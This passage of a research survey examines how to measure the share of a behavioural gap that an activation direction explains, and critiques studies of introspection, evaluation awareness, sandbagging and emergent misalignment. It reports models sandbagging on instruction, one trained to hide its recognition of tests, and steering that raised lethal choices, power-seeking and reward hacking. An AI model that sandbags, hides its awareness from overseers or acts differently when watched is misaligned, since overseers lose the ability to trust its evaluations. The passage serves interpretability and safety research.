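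The exception was Gemma-2-9B, which compresses large logits to keep them within a fixed limit. The best direction exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of the model's 71 tasks, but in none without the limit. Compression changes the gradient as the activation moves, so a large enough swap can have an effect that the midpoint gradient doesn't predict.

Attention causes larger errors at earlier layers. If a position receives 1% of an attention head's weight, its attention score has to rise by about 4.6 before it receives half. Small increases in the score barely change the weight, but larger ones raise it quickly. A learned direction can raise the score enough to have a large effect even when the actual difference between the conditions doesn't.

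At 4,894 of the 18,221 locations, at least one of three trained directions exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly by changing attention. The predicted excess had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured excess, so it partly predicts where trained directions will overshoot. But it doesn't reliably estimate their effects, so measuring a behavioural share at these layers requires an intervention.

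## Measuring the behavioural share by intervention

The most direct way to measure a behavioural share is to swap one part of the activation between two conditions and measure how far the behaviour shifts towards that of the other condition. The share is this shift divided by the total difference in behaviour between the two conditions. The same direction can have a different share depending on which condition we start from.

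### The procedure

We need paired prompts, a direction u fitted on other data, and a site, meaning one layer and one token position. We call the activations at the site h_T in the test run and h_D in the deployment run.

1. Measure the average margin in each condition. The difference is the behavioural gap.
2. Patch the whole state at the site from the deployment run into the test run, and record the change in margin.
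3. Swap only the component along u, by replacing h_T with h_T + (u·(h_D − h_T))u.
4. Swap only the rest, by replacing h_T with h_D − (u·(h_D − h_T))u.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in the other direction, copying from the test run into the deployment run.
6. Divide each change by the gap.

The whole-state result from step 2 is the reference for the later steps. If intervening on the whole state recovers 40% of the gap and intervening on the component along u recovers 30%, then u accounts for three quarters of the effect that passes through the site. If the whole state recovers nothing, a small effect of u is evidence about the site rather than the direction. A large effect would be suspect, because a direction trained to produce an effect can have a larger one than the whole state.

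Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that whole-state patching recovers exactly 100% of the gap when applied either to the last layer at the last token or to all positions of one layer together. The second option requires prompts with the same number of tokens, aligned position by position. Test-like and deployment-like prompts rarely have the same length, so the last layer is usually the place to check the code, and any result other than 100% there indicates a bug.

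Suppose the margin is 4 in deployment and 0 in the test, and the site accounts for the full gap. If the component comes from deployment and the rest comes from the test, the margin is 2. If the component comes from the test and the rest comes from deployment, the margin is 3.

| Swap | Margin before | Margin after | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component, into the test run | 0 | 2 | 50% |
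| Rest, into the test run | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Component, into the deployment run | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Rest, into the deployment run | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The component's share is 50% or 25%, and the two parts add up to 125% in one direction and 75% in the other.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

In the example, moving the component changes the margin by 2 when the rest comes from the test run, but only by 1 when the rest comes from deployment. The difference is the interaction between the two parts. If m(D, T) is the margin with the component from deployment and the rest from the test, then

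interaction = m(D, D) − m(D, T) − m(T, D) + m(T, T) = 4 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −1

This is −25% of the gap. The measured shares add up to 100% minus the interaction in the test run and 100% plus the interaction in the deployment run.

The table contains only two mixed states, each listed twice. Putting deployment's component into the test run produces the same activation as putting the test's rest into the deployment run. At a site that carries the full gap, the shares from these two interventions must therefore add up to 100%, as must the shares from the other two. Averaging each part's share over both runs gives 37.5% for the component and 62.5% for the rest. These averages always add up to 100% at such a site, but they split the interaction equally, which is only a convention. At other sites, the same mixed activation can produce different margins because other parts of the network differ between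 the two runs.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this interaction for activation patching from causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Restoring a component in the altered run measures its effect alone, while removing it from the intact run measures that effect plus the interaction. They prove that the interaction is zero if either part is the same in both conditions or if the effects of the two parts add. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how much both parts change between conditions and on the curvature of the network's response.

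The two directions of intervention give more similar results when the prompts are closely matched. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their effects in each direction on completing a sentence with the right name. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the comparison prompt only swapped the names. The correlation fell to 0.509 when the comparison prompt contained no repeated name, and to 0.15 for the same prompts in GPT-2 medium. Test-like and deployment-like prompts often differ by much more than a name, so a share measured in only one direction may not hold in the other.

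Redundancy is a common source of interaction. One head in GPT-2 small raised the margin by 2.58 when restored alone, but removing it from the intact run lowered the margin by only 0.29, because the rest of the network already produced much of the same effect. Other heads had almost no effect when restored alone but contributed when the heads that depend on them were active.

Interactions between groups can be larger still. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the margin by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The two groups' separate effects are therefore 129% and 39% of the combined effect. Replacing the 118 heads after the 26 had been replaced raised the margin by 1.08, so even the sign of their effect depended on whether the 26 had been replaced.

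*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores each set of heads on removal and recovery together, so a set can't score well just because it works in one direction.

### Why projecting out and steering give other answers

Projecting out sets the component along u to zero, which may be far from its value in either condition. Suppose the component averages 10 in deployment and 12 in the test, and the margin falls by 0.5 for each unit. The margin is 2 in deployment and −1 in the test, so the total gap is 3. A component swap lowers the test component from 12 to 10 and raises the margin by 1, which is 33% of the gap. Projecting out lowers the component from 12 to 0 and raises the margin by 6, which is 200% of the gap. The margin is then 5, far above its deployment value of 2.

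*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model with one block. The effect of patching a component depends on how much it differs between two prompts, while the effect of removing it depends on how large it is in one of them, and the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If several components can each produce the behaviour, patching in any one may be enough to produce it, even though removing one may change nothing.

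*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports the drop in unwanted completions when a component is set to zero, which is not a share of a difference between two conditions.

A milder version replaces the component with an average value instead of zero. In the example, setting the component to 11 in both conditions would raise the test margin by 0.5, or 17% of the gap. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses this version to remove the variation along selected directions while keeping the average activation, and repeats the test with random subspaces. *Beyond Importance* (2026) both swaps and zeroes the same components, and divides the two effects by the same number to make them comparable.

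In steering, the experimenter chooses how far to shift the activations along u, and that choice can produce almost any share. In the example, subtracting 2 units closes 33% of the gap, subtracting 6 closes all of it, and subtracting 12 closes 200%. Only the 2-unit shift matches the distance the model itself moves along u. Steering by the average difference in the component therefore approximates a component swap, but it ignores variation between prompts.

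Swaps can also create activations that the model never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They also found departures from natural activations in practice, including when patching along a mean-difference direction.

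Grant and colleagues consider a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and harmful if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Whether a departure is harmless can depend on the claim being tested. Comparing the distances between patched and natural activations with the distances among natural ones is a useful check. A component swap never moves the activation further than the full difference between the two runs, but projecting out the component can.

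### Splitting concept vectors in two

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), used component swaps to test whether one direction explains a model's ability to detect concepts injected into its activations. They added a vector for a concept such as "bread" at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma3-27B, at four times the vector's original length, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Each vector was the activation for a prompt about the concept minus the average activation for 100 unrelated words. Another language model judged the answers. Gemma never reported an injected thought when there was none.

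Detection rates varied from 0% to 100% across 500 concepts. Macar and colleagues classed the 242 concepts with rates of at least 32% as successes and the other 258 as failures. They split each concept vector into a residual and a component along the mean difference between these groups. Then they replaced one part with the same part of a random concept from the other group.

The two conditions here are groups of concepts rather than kinds of prompt. Only the injected vector differs between runs, so swapping the whole vector would produce the full gap of 57.3 percentage points. The detection rates come from Macar and colleagues, and this report calculates the shares in the table by dividing each change in detection rate by that gap.

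| Swap | Detection rate | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Component, in detected concepts | 66.1% → 39.0% | 47% |
| Residual, in detected concepts | 66.1% → 44.4% | 38% |
| Component, in undetected concepts | 8.8% → 34.2% | 44% |
| Residual, in undetected concepts | 8.8% → 32.8% | 42% |

The component explains slightly more of the gap than the other part does in both groups, but neither comes close to explaining all of it. Their shares add up to 85% for detected concepts and 86% for undetected ones.

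Interaction can't be the only reason for both shortfalls, because it would raise one sum above 100% whenever it lowered the other below 100%. Each kind of mixed vector appears twice, with different detection rates. Detected concepts with a component from an undetected one had a detection rate of 39.0%, while undetected concepts with a residual from a detected one had a rate of 32.8%. The rates for the opposite mixture were 44.4% and 34.2%. The random choice of partners may account for part of these differences. Until the rest is explained, the shares are uncertain by perhaps ten percentage points or more.

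The effect of the residual is evidence that the detection rate isn't a linear function of the injected vector. Removing the component along the mean difference gives the groups' residuals the same average. If the rate were linear, swapping residuals at random would therefore leave each group's average rate unchanged, but it changed by 22 to 24 points.

The three kinds of share also differ here. By construction, 100% of the average difference lies along the mean-difference direction. After the concept vectors were rescaled to equal length, their first principal component had a cosine of 0.97 with that direction and accounted for 18.4% of the variance. The mean-difference direction's behavioural share was 44% to 47%.

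In another experiment, Macar and colleagues tested the single-direction explanation without splitting any vectors. They took pairs of concepts and steered once with the difference between their vectors and once with its negative. If the model reported an injection whenever the projection onto one direction exceeded a threshold, at most one of the two could trigger a report. Both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of undetected ones. This rules out a one-sided threshold on a single direction, although a model that responded to large projections of either sign could produce the same result.

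Regressions showed a similar pattern. The projection onto the mean difference predicted 30.9% of the variance in detection rates between concepts, and a linear function of the whole concept vector predicted 44.4%. A regression on 4,500 features from later layers predicted 62.4%. These percentages measure prediction, so they aren't behavioural shares either.

The direction that best predicted detection did not account for most of the difference in detection. Macar and colleagues repeated the swaps with the direction from the regression on whole vectors. Swapping the component along this direction lowered detection from 65.3% to 49.6% for detected concepts (28% of the gap) and raised it from 9.2% to 17.9% for undetected ones (16%). Swapping the residual accounted for 60% and 48% of the gap, respectively. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probing and steering is consistent with this result.

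Swapping features in later layers gave even more lopsided results. Macar and colleagues identified about 441,000 features that each carry weak evidence of an injection. Resetting all of them to their values from an ordinary run lowered the detection rate from 38.6% to 13.8%, closing 64% of the gap between injected and ordinary runs. Copying their injected values into an ordinary run raised detection to only about 10.5%, closing 27% of the gap. The estimated share of the effect therefore depends heavily on which experiment researchers run.

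### Controls for the size of the disturbance

Any large enough change to an activation can alter the output, so we need to know what an unrelated change of the same size would do. Swapping the component along a random direction is a weak control, because it barely moves the activation. A stricter control adds a random vector with the same length as the change made by swapping along the probe direction. Drawing that vector from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations also keeps it within the directions the model normally uses.

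Another control swaps the component between two prompts from the same condition. For concept vectors, this would mean swapping components between two detected concepts. Neither would receive an undetected concept's component, so any fall in detection would measure the harm from combining parts of different concepts.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such controls for steering in *The Confidence Manifold*. They used 200 TruthfulQA questions to fit a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, then steered six models along it on the other 617. At the strongest positive and negative doses, the added vector was a quarter as long as the average activation. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell from the strongest negative dose to the strongest positive one.

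| Model | Fitted direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

In Qwen2-7B, the fitted direction had a clear effect (p < 0.001) and the controls did not (p = 0.81 and 0.92). The evidence for Gemma is much weaker, since both controls changed the error rate more than the fitted direction did. Cho and colleagues subtract the orthogonal control's effect from the fitted direction's effect and report a "specificity" of 7.3 points, but most of that difference arises because the control shifted the error rate in the opposite direction. If the answers at the two doses were independent, the difference between two error rates near 50% would have a standard error of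 about 2.8 points, so none of Gemma's three effects is clearly different from zero. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both doses used the same questions.

The two controls are also less informative than they seem. The orthogonal direction was a random direction with its component along the fitted one removed. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction is already almost orthogonal to the fitted one, so removing that component hardly changes it. Testing many random directions and reporting the distribution of their absolute effects would be more informative.

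None of these effects is a behavioural share, because the experiment has no gap between two conditions to divide by. Cho and colleagues also removed the correctness direction from stored activations, which reduced a classifier's AUROC to about 0.5, and used DAS to estimate that at most five dimensions have a causal role. But both tests measured the predictions of a classifier trained on the activations. Supporting a claim about the model's behaviour requires putting the altered activations back into the model.

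### Side effects, dose and scale

Steering along a direction can change the measured behaviour by changing something broader. When Macar and colleagues steered Gemma along their mean-difference direction on unrelated prompts, its answers became more enthusiastic and assertive, and less cautious. A more assertive model might say "yes" more often whether or not a concept was injected, so studies need to report the rate of false reports alongside the detection rate. The equivalent check for a test direction is to measure the same swap on unrelated text and compare directions at equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

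We can vary the dose of a swap by moving the component a quarter, half or three quarters of the way to its value in the other condition. A steady change in the margin as the dose increases supports the first-order account, while a sudden jump suggests a threshold. Moving the component past its value in the other condition shows what the direction could do, but doesn't measure its effect between the two conditions.

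Macar and colleagues ran a similar test by injecting vectors on the line from the average undetected concept to the average detected one. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50% only at 1.15 times the distance between the averages. The average detected concept therefore triggered detection less than half the time, although the individual concepts did so 66.1% of the time. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each concept, so this result also suggests the residuals matter.

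Rates have floors and ceilings that distort shares. An undetected concept with a rate of 8.8% can't lose more than 8.8 points, however harmful a swap is. Converting the average rates to log odds removes these limits, and changes the component's share from 47% to 37% in detected concepts and from 44% to 56% in undetected ones. The two parts then add up to 67% in detected concepts and 110% in undetected ones. It would be better to convert each concept's rate before averaging, but 63 concepts had a rate of zero, for which the log odds are undefined, a problem that a margin computed from logits avoids.

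### Intervals for a ratio

A share is unstable when the gap is small. Suppose a swap changes accuracy by 2 points and the gap is 4 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 7. Even if we knew the effect of the swap exactly, the share could be anywhere from 29% to 200%. When the interval for the gap includes zero, we should report the effect in its original units and leave out the share.

The share also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. If two questions have gaps of 4 and 0.1, and the swap changes their margins by 2 and 0.3, their shares are 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Dividing the total change by the total gap, which is equivalent to dividing the averages, gives 2.3/4.1, or 56%. Tanyel and Ayvaz use this second method. They also keep only tasks with at least 20 independent pairs of prompts and a total effect whose interval lies above zero.

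We bootstrap the share by resampling whole pairs of prompts, including the swaps in both directions, and recomputing the numerator and denominator from the same resample. Both depend on the same unaltered runs, so resampling them separately would give the wrong interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a defined population of interventions. An interval for one direction fixed in advance therefore doesn't apply to the best of 50 directions, so we need to measure the best direction again on new prompts.

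## Judging claims about evaluation awareness and sandbagging

To claim that a model behaves differently because it represents being tested, we need to know how much its behaviour differs between test and deployment, how far its activations move along the test direction, and how much of the behavioural difference disappears when we reverse that movement. Most studies of evaluation awareness measure only one or two of these. They typically report how well a probe detects tests and how behaviour changes when the experimenters steer along the probe's direction, but not how far the model's own activations move along it.

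### Steering one layer or three

Nayan and colleagues built mean-difference probes for 35 open models and tested them on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset that resemble either tests or deployment. The best probe, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had an AUROC of 0.86. The average over that model's layers was 0.56, so part of the 0.86 may come from picking the best layer.

Nayan and colleagues also steered several models and measured how well each could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Steering at a single layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.017 in Gemma2-9B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random vector changed it by 0.009. They conclude that changing behaviour requires intervening at several layers.

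This is plausible, because later layers can recompute a signal from the prompt after we change it at an earlier one. Suppose three layers each detect the test, and any one of them is enough to change the behaviour. Restoring one layer to its deployment state then recovers 0% of the behavioural gap, but restoring all three recovers 100%. So a feature can have a behavioural share of zero at one site and a large share across several. This is another reason to compare a null result with whole-state patching at the same site.

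However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers. The three-layer result comes from a different model, and adding a vector three times at a strength of 0.8 is probably a larger intervention than adding it once at up to 1.2.

AUROC is also a poor measure of what steering does. It depends only on how the prompts rank, so steering that makes every prompt seem equally more test-like leaves it unchanged. Single-layer steering could have changed many answers without affecting the AUROC. In the three-layer experiment, steering towards deployment cut the proportion of real conversations that Llama labelled as evaluations from 67% to 46%, and the proportion of evaluations it labelled correctly from 79% to 52%. The AUROC fell to 0.601, but a random vector of the same strength lowered it almost as far, to 0.608, while raising both proportions.

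Steering towards evaluation with the three-layer vector also raised the success rate of 200 harmful HarmBench requests by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests, while steering towards deployment made the model safer. People usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better when they detect a test. To calculate what share of the behavioural difference the vector explains, we would need the difference in compliance between matched test and deployment prompts, and how far the model's activations move along the vector between them.

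### Mentioning a test and labelling one

In all six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the direction from their 16 prompt pairs separated real user messages from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. To measure whether the models mention being tested, they had each model answer 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and another language model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). In every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0.

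The probe hardly predicted these scores. Its rank correlation with them stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models its strongest correlation was weaker than the strongest one for random directions. Yet steering towards evaluation raised the average score by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B.

These results are compatible because the correlation also depends on how much the prompts already differ along the direction, while the effect of steering does not. Many scores were zero, so there was also little variation to predict. The strongest steering vectors were as long as the average activation vector, probably much longer than the shift in activations between conditions.

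All the steering prompts came from MASK, so there is no deployment condition and therefore no behavioural difference to divide by. Heidari and colleagues could calculate the share of the behavioural difference that their direction explains by also scoring answers to matched deployment prompts and then swapping only the component along that direction.

Their comparison of training stages shows that a model's sensitivity to steering can change while the direction stays almost the same. The directions before and after supervised fine-tuning had a cosine of 0.72 in Olmo3-7B and 0.83 in Olmo3-32B, so each direction accounts for 52% of the other's squared length in the smaller model and 69% in the larger one. After supervised fine-tuning, the direction barely moved (cosines of at least 0.998), but the effect of steering continued to change.

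Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, measured a different outcome, the model's classification of a prompt. They took 200 prompts that six small models confidently labelled as evaluations and recorded how often an intervention changed the label to deployment. Steering four layers changed 27% of the labels on average, rewriting the prompt to remove test-like wording changed 48%, and doing both changed about 70%.

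We can learn from these figures how to make a prompt look less like a test to the model, but not whether the model would then answer it differently. It would also help to know how many labels change when random directions are used at the same layers, and how steering affects prompts the model already labels as deployment. If steering pushes every answer towards "deployment", a high rate of changed labels could reflect a bias in the answer rather than a loss of awareness.

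### A direction that steers but doesn't detect

This research is difficult partly because nobody knows which prompts a model has recognised as tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to solve this by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. They also trained it to leave this recognition out of its written reasoning.

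Donnelly and colleagues tested the direction from Hua et al.'s 16 prompt pairs, the same pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. Just before the model began to reason, this direction predicted the marker no better than chance on three of four sets of prompts, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.49. It did well on the fourth, BBH, but they consider that result specific to the benchmark. The best of the three families of detection methods they tried had a median AUROC of 0.72.

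But steering along the same direction at six layers changed how often the marker appeared. The last column of this table divides the effect of steering towards deployment by the effect of telling the model it is not being evaluated.

| Prompts | No intervention | Told it is not an evaluation | Steered towards deployment | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 0.1% | 90.6% | 9% |
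| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% | 21% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 0.9% | 37.9% | 41% |
| SG-Bench jailbreaks | 19.8% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 67% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 95% |

The ratio ranges from 9% to 95% for one model, one direction and one dose. Much of this range arises because rates can't exceed 100% and the marker appeared on almost every MMLU prompt. In log odds, steering had a slightly larger effect on MMLU (3.5) than on WildChat (3.0), although judging by the ratios, it seemed to work ten times better on WildChat.

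None of the ratios measures how much of the behavioural difference the direction explains, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the dose. The marker is also a trained response, so changing it doesn't show that the direction affects how safely or how well a model behaves.

### Sandbagging

Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Their probes regained less than 5% of this 43-point gap, steering with the best sparse autoencoder feature regained 25%, and adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt regained 83%.

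The 25% regained by the best feature is less impressive given that a feature labelled as Japanese emoticons and cute text expressions regained 21.8%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have worked partly as targeted noise. The 83% shows that the model still had the knowledge, but the added sentence could have weakened the instruction to underperform without changing whether the model thought it was being tested.

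In June 2026, an independent researcher ran a more controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fitted a mean-difference direction to prompts that crossed context with format, so that only a short phrase distinguished evaluation from deployment. The direction had an AUROC of about 0.81 on new framings with matched formats, compared with about 0.64 for the controls. At layer 24, it detected the original framings almost perfectly (0.99), but its AUROC on new ones was only 0.635, compared with 0.898 at layer 12. The researcher therefore used layer 12 for the main test, following a rule fixed before any steering.

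The researcher instructed the model to sandbag on 300 questions and steered it at nine strengths from −2 to 2. Accuracy changed by −1.77 percentage points between the two extremes, against a preregistered threshold of 5 points. This change was not significantly larger than the changes from 24 random directions (p = 0.20). Projecting out the direction moved accuracy towards its honest level, but not far enough to meet the preregistered criteria. At layer 24, steering changed accuracy by 11.3 points in the wrong direction, and steering with random directions changed it by about as much.

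The model answered 153 of the 300 questions correctly under honest instructions, and got 100 of these wrong when told to sandbag. That is a loss of about 33 points, ignoring any questions it got right only when sandbagging, so the swing of 1.77 points was roughly 5% of the loss. The 5% figure isn't a behavioural share, because the doses don't correspond to the model's own movement along the direction.

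The researcher cautions that the steering was fairly weak. Even at the highest strengths, the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts hardly changed (a divergence of about 0.001), and its answers stayed coherent. Stronger steering might have had an effect. Sadeghi and Becker detected steering effects at divergences only slightly larger than this, but they measured margins, which are more sensitive than accuracy. Measuring the margin on the same 300 questions would make the null result more informative.

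The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would sandbag. Its AUROC was 0.54 at layer 24 and between 0.42 and 0.55 across the layers tested, with a standard error of about 0.05. This isn't surprising if all the questions had the same instruction, since their framing would hardly have varied. The labels were also uncertain. The main method counted a question as sandbagged if the model answered it correctly only under honest instructions. A second method tested whether adding noise to the model's weights brought back the correct answer. The two methods agreed on only 82 of 153 questions (54%), and the researcher suspects that sandbagging isn't well defined for individual questions.

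In both experiments an instruction caused the sandbagging, so the results are only weak evidence about a model that underperforms because it has detected a test. Testing whether detection causes underperformance requires a model that underperforms only on test-like prompts, without being told to. Researchers would then need to swap the component along the test direction between matched prompts.

### The automated-grading vector

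Some evaluation-related directions change safety behaviour. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* finds that steering test awareness significantly affects safety alignment in open reasoning models, and that the effects differ between models. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* uses 270 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt states that a script will check the answer and the other that a human will evaluate it. The mean difference in activations between the two prompts was added to the activations of Qwen3.6-27B at layer 36 alone.

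Steering towards automated grading made the model more likely to choose lethal and corporate-espionage actions in simulated office scenarios, and more likely to seek power and kill in text adventures. It also lowered scores on TruthfulQA. Steering towards human grading generally had the opposite effects, but it increased cheating on one test with impossible coding tasks. Steering had no clear effect on refusals of harmful requests. So single-layer steering can have substantial effects, and Nayan and colleagues' weak single-layer results don't apply to every evaluation-related direction.

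It's less clear what this direction represents. A commenter on the post pointed out that the prompts varied both the grader (machine or human) and the criterion (correctness or overall quality). The commenter crossed these in new prompts to get a direction for each, and found cosines of 0.66 and 0.76 with the original vector. Their separate activation shares are therefore 44% and 57%, which add up to 101%, but the plane they span contains only 76% of the vector's squared length because the two directions overlap, as in the earlier example where the shares depended on the order of removal.

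The reader then removed this overlap and steered with each part separately. The table shows the results at strengths of −0.1 and +0.1, where positive strengths steer towards a machine or towards correctness. A model that gives good answers even when the grading rule rewards something else should have a lower reward-hacking score.

| Vector | Lethal action chosen | Reward-hacking score |
|---|---|---|
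| Original | 54% → 88% | 13 → 23 |
| Grader only | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 |
| Criterion only | 56% → 78% | 18 → 15 |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 18 → 17 |

The grader part reproduced the change in reward hacking, while the criterion part reproduced most of the change in lethal actions. Any share of the behavioural difference attributed to the original vector would therefore combine at least two effects. The evidence on lethal actions is weaker at larger doses, because at ±0.3 the random vector also moved the rate of lethal actions from 54% to 36%. It moved the rate of leaking documents from 94% to 48%.

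The experimenters take their results as evidence that the model adopts different personas in different contexts. In reply to comments, they guessed that the effects are unrelated to evaluation awareness. They also mention that preliminary prompting experiments gave results in the same direction as steering. To find out how much of a real behavioural difference the vector explains, they would also need to measure how far such prompts move the activations along it.

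### Capability tests and safety tests

Models can also attribute different purposes to a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) chose 55 harmful requests that often led Qwen3-32B to mention being tested, and generated 500 responses to each. They used another language model to sort these mentions by whether they described a test of what Qwen can do, such as following instructions, or of what it is willing to do.

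| Mention of a test in the response | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Capability test | 42.6% |
| Safety test | 79.8% |
| Both | 54.1% |
| Neither specified | 77.2% |

In these figures, mentions of capability tests and safety tests both go with more refusals than no mention, by 8 and 45 points respectively, although Zhuang and Aranguri describe them as having opposite relationships with refusal. The requests may explain part of the difference between the two increases, since some are more likely than others to prompt both a refusal and a particular kind of mention. Averaging the rates by request narrows the gap, giving increases of 10 and 35 points.

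To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted short phrases into the reasoning of responses that hadn't mentioned a test. They report that 10 of 11 phrases shifted compliance in the predicted direction compared with a generic phrase about being tested. In the results section, they write that safety phrases increased compliance. This contradicts the paper's discussion and its comparisons of refusal rates, so they probably swapped compliance and refusal. The largest highlighted contrast, 21.9 points, relies on the phrase "my ability to refuse", which could encourage refusal regardless of whether the model believes it is being tested. These interventions change the text and not a component of the activation, so they don't measure how much of the behavioural difference a probe direction explains.

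The distinction between capability tests and safety tests still affects how we interpret steering. Zhuang and Aranguri steered the model towards evaluation with Hua et al.'s vector. Among responses that mentioned a test, the share mentioning only a capability test rose from 29% to 57%, and the share mentioning only a safety test fell from 44% to 19%. Before steering, the model complied in 57% of responses that mentioned a capability test and 25% of those that mentioned a safety test. If these two rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised average compliance across the two groups from 38% to 49%. A similar shift might explain why Nayan and colleagues found that steering Llama towards evaluation made it comply with more harmful requests, but they didn't separate the two kinds of mention.

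### Whether evaluation awareness is one variable

If evaluation awareness were a single variable, different measurements of it should agree. Nayan and colleagues compared six measurements across their models and found only one significant correlation among 15 pairs. Models that were better at identifying evaluations from transcripts changed their compliance less when harmful requests were reframed (ρ = −0.79), even after controlling for model size. But the ability to identify evaluations barely correlated with how well a probe could detect evaluations (ρ = −0.11). Measurement noise could weaken such correlations, so the lack of agreement alone doesn't rule out a common cause.

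The effects of different prompts are harder to explain with a single scale from deployment to evaluation. Average compliance with HarmBench requests across 35 models was 18.0%. It fell to 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the response. If such a scale controlled compliance, the two statements should have had opposite effects.

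Donnelly and colleagues' model also responded differently to "not an evaluation" and "deployment". On MMLU questions, the first statement reduced the marker rate from 99.7% to 0.1%, but the second reduced it only to 98.3%. This is reasonable, since developers can also evaluate a deployed model. The marker appeared more often on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often on those it had described as possible tests of its behaviour (−0.09).

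How often a model recognises a test and how often it mentions one can change in opposite directions. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned being tested less often when not asked (2.3% against 11.0%). According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, awareness in simulated misconduct scenarios depends on whether the task is plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario is.

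Steering concepts other than evaluation awareness can also change how much of it is measured. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) finds that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy increases evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A direction that makes a model mention tests more often may therefore represent sycophancy towards the researcher.

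The evidence fits several related variables better than one. A direction fitted to exam-style questions may account for most of the behavioural gap on those questions but very little of the gap on tests of refusal. If the two kinds of test are pooled, the share of the gap explained depends on how many of each the dataset contains. It is therefore better to fit directions and measure gaps separately for each kind, then test every direction on both.

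## Judging claims about emergent misalignment and refusal

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a list of 48.

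The two conditions are now two models, one before fine-tuning and one after. The fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so their coordinates still largely correspond, and we can subtract one model's activation from the other's on the same prompt. This difference includes everything that fine-tuning changed. Many studies instead use only the fine-tuned model, and subtract its average activation over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. That difference includes anything that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones, such as their style.

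Soligo and colleagues used the second method in 2025 on models trained on different datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting directions had cosines mostly above 0.8, so in most pairs each direction accounted for more than 64% of the other's squared length. Soligo and colleagues concluded that different training sets converge on much the same representation of misalignment.

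### A persona subspace that precedes fine-tuning

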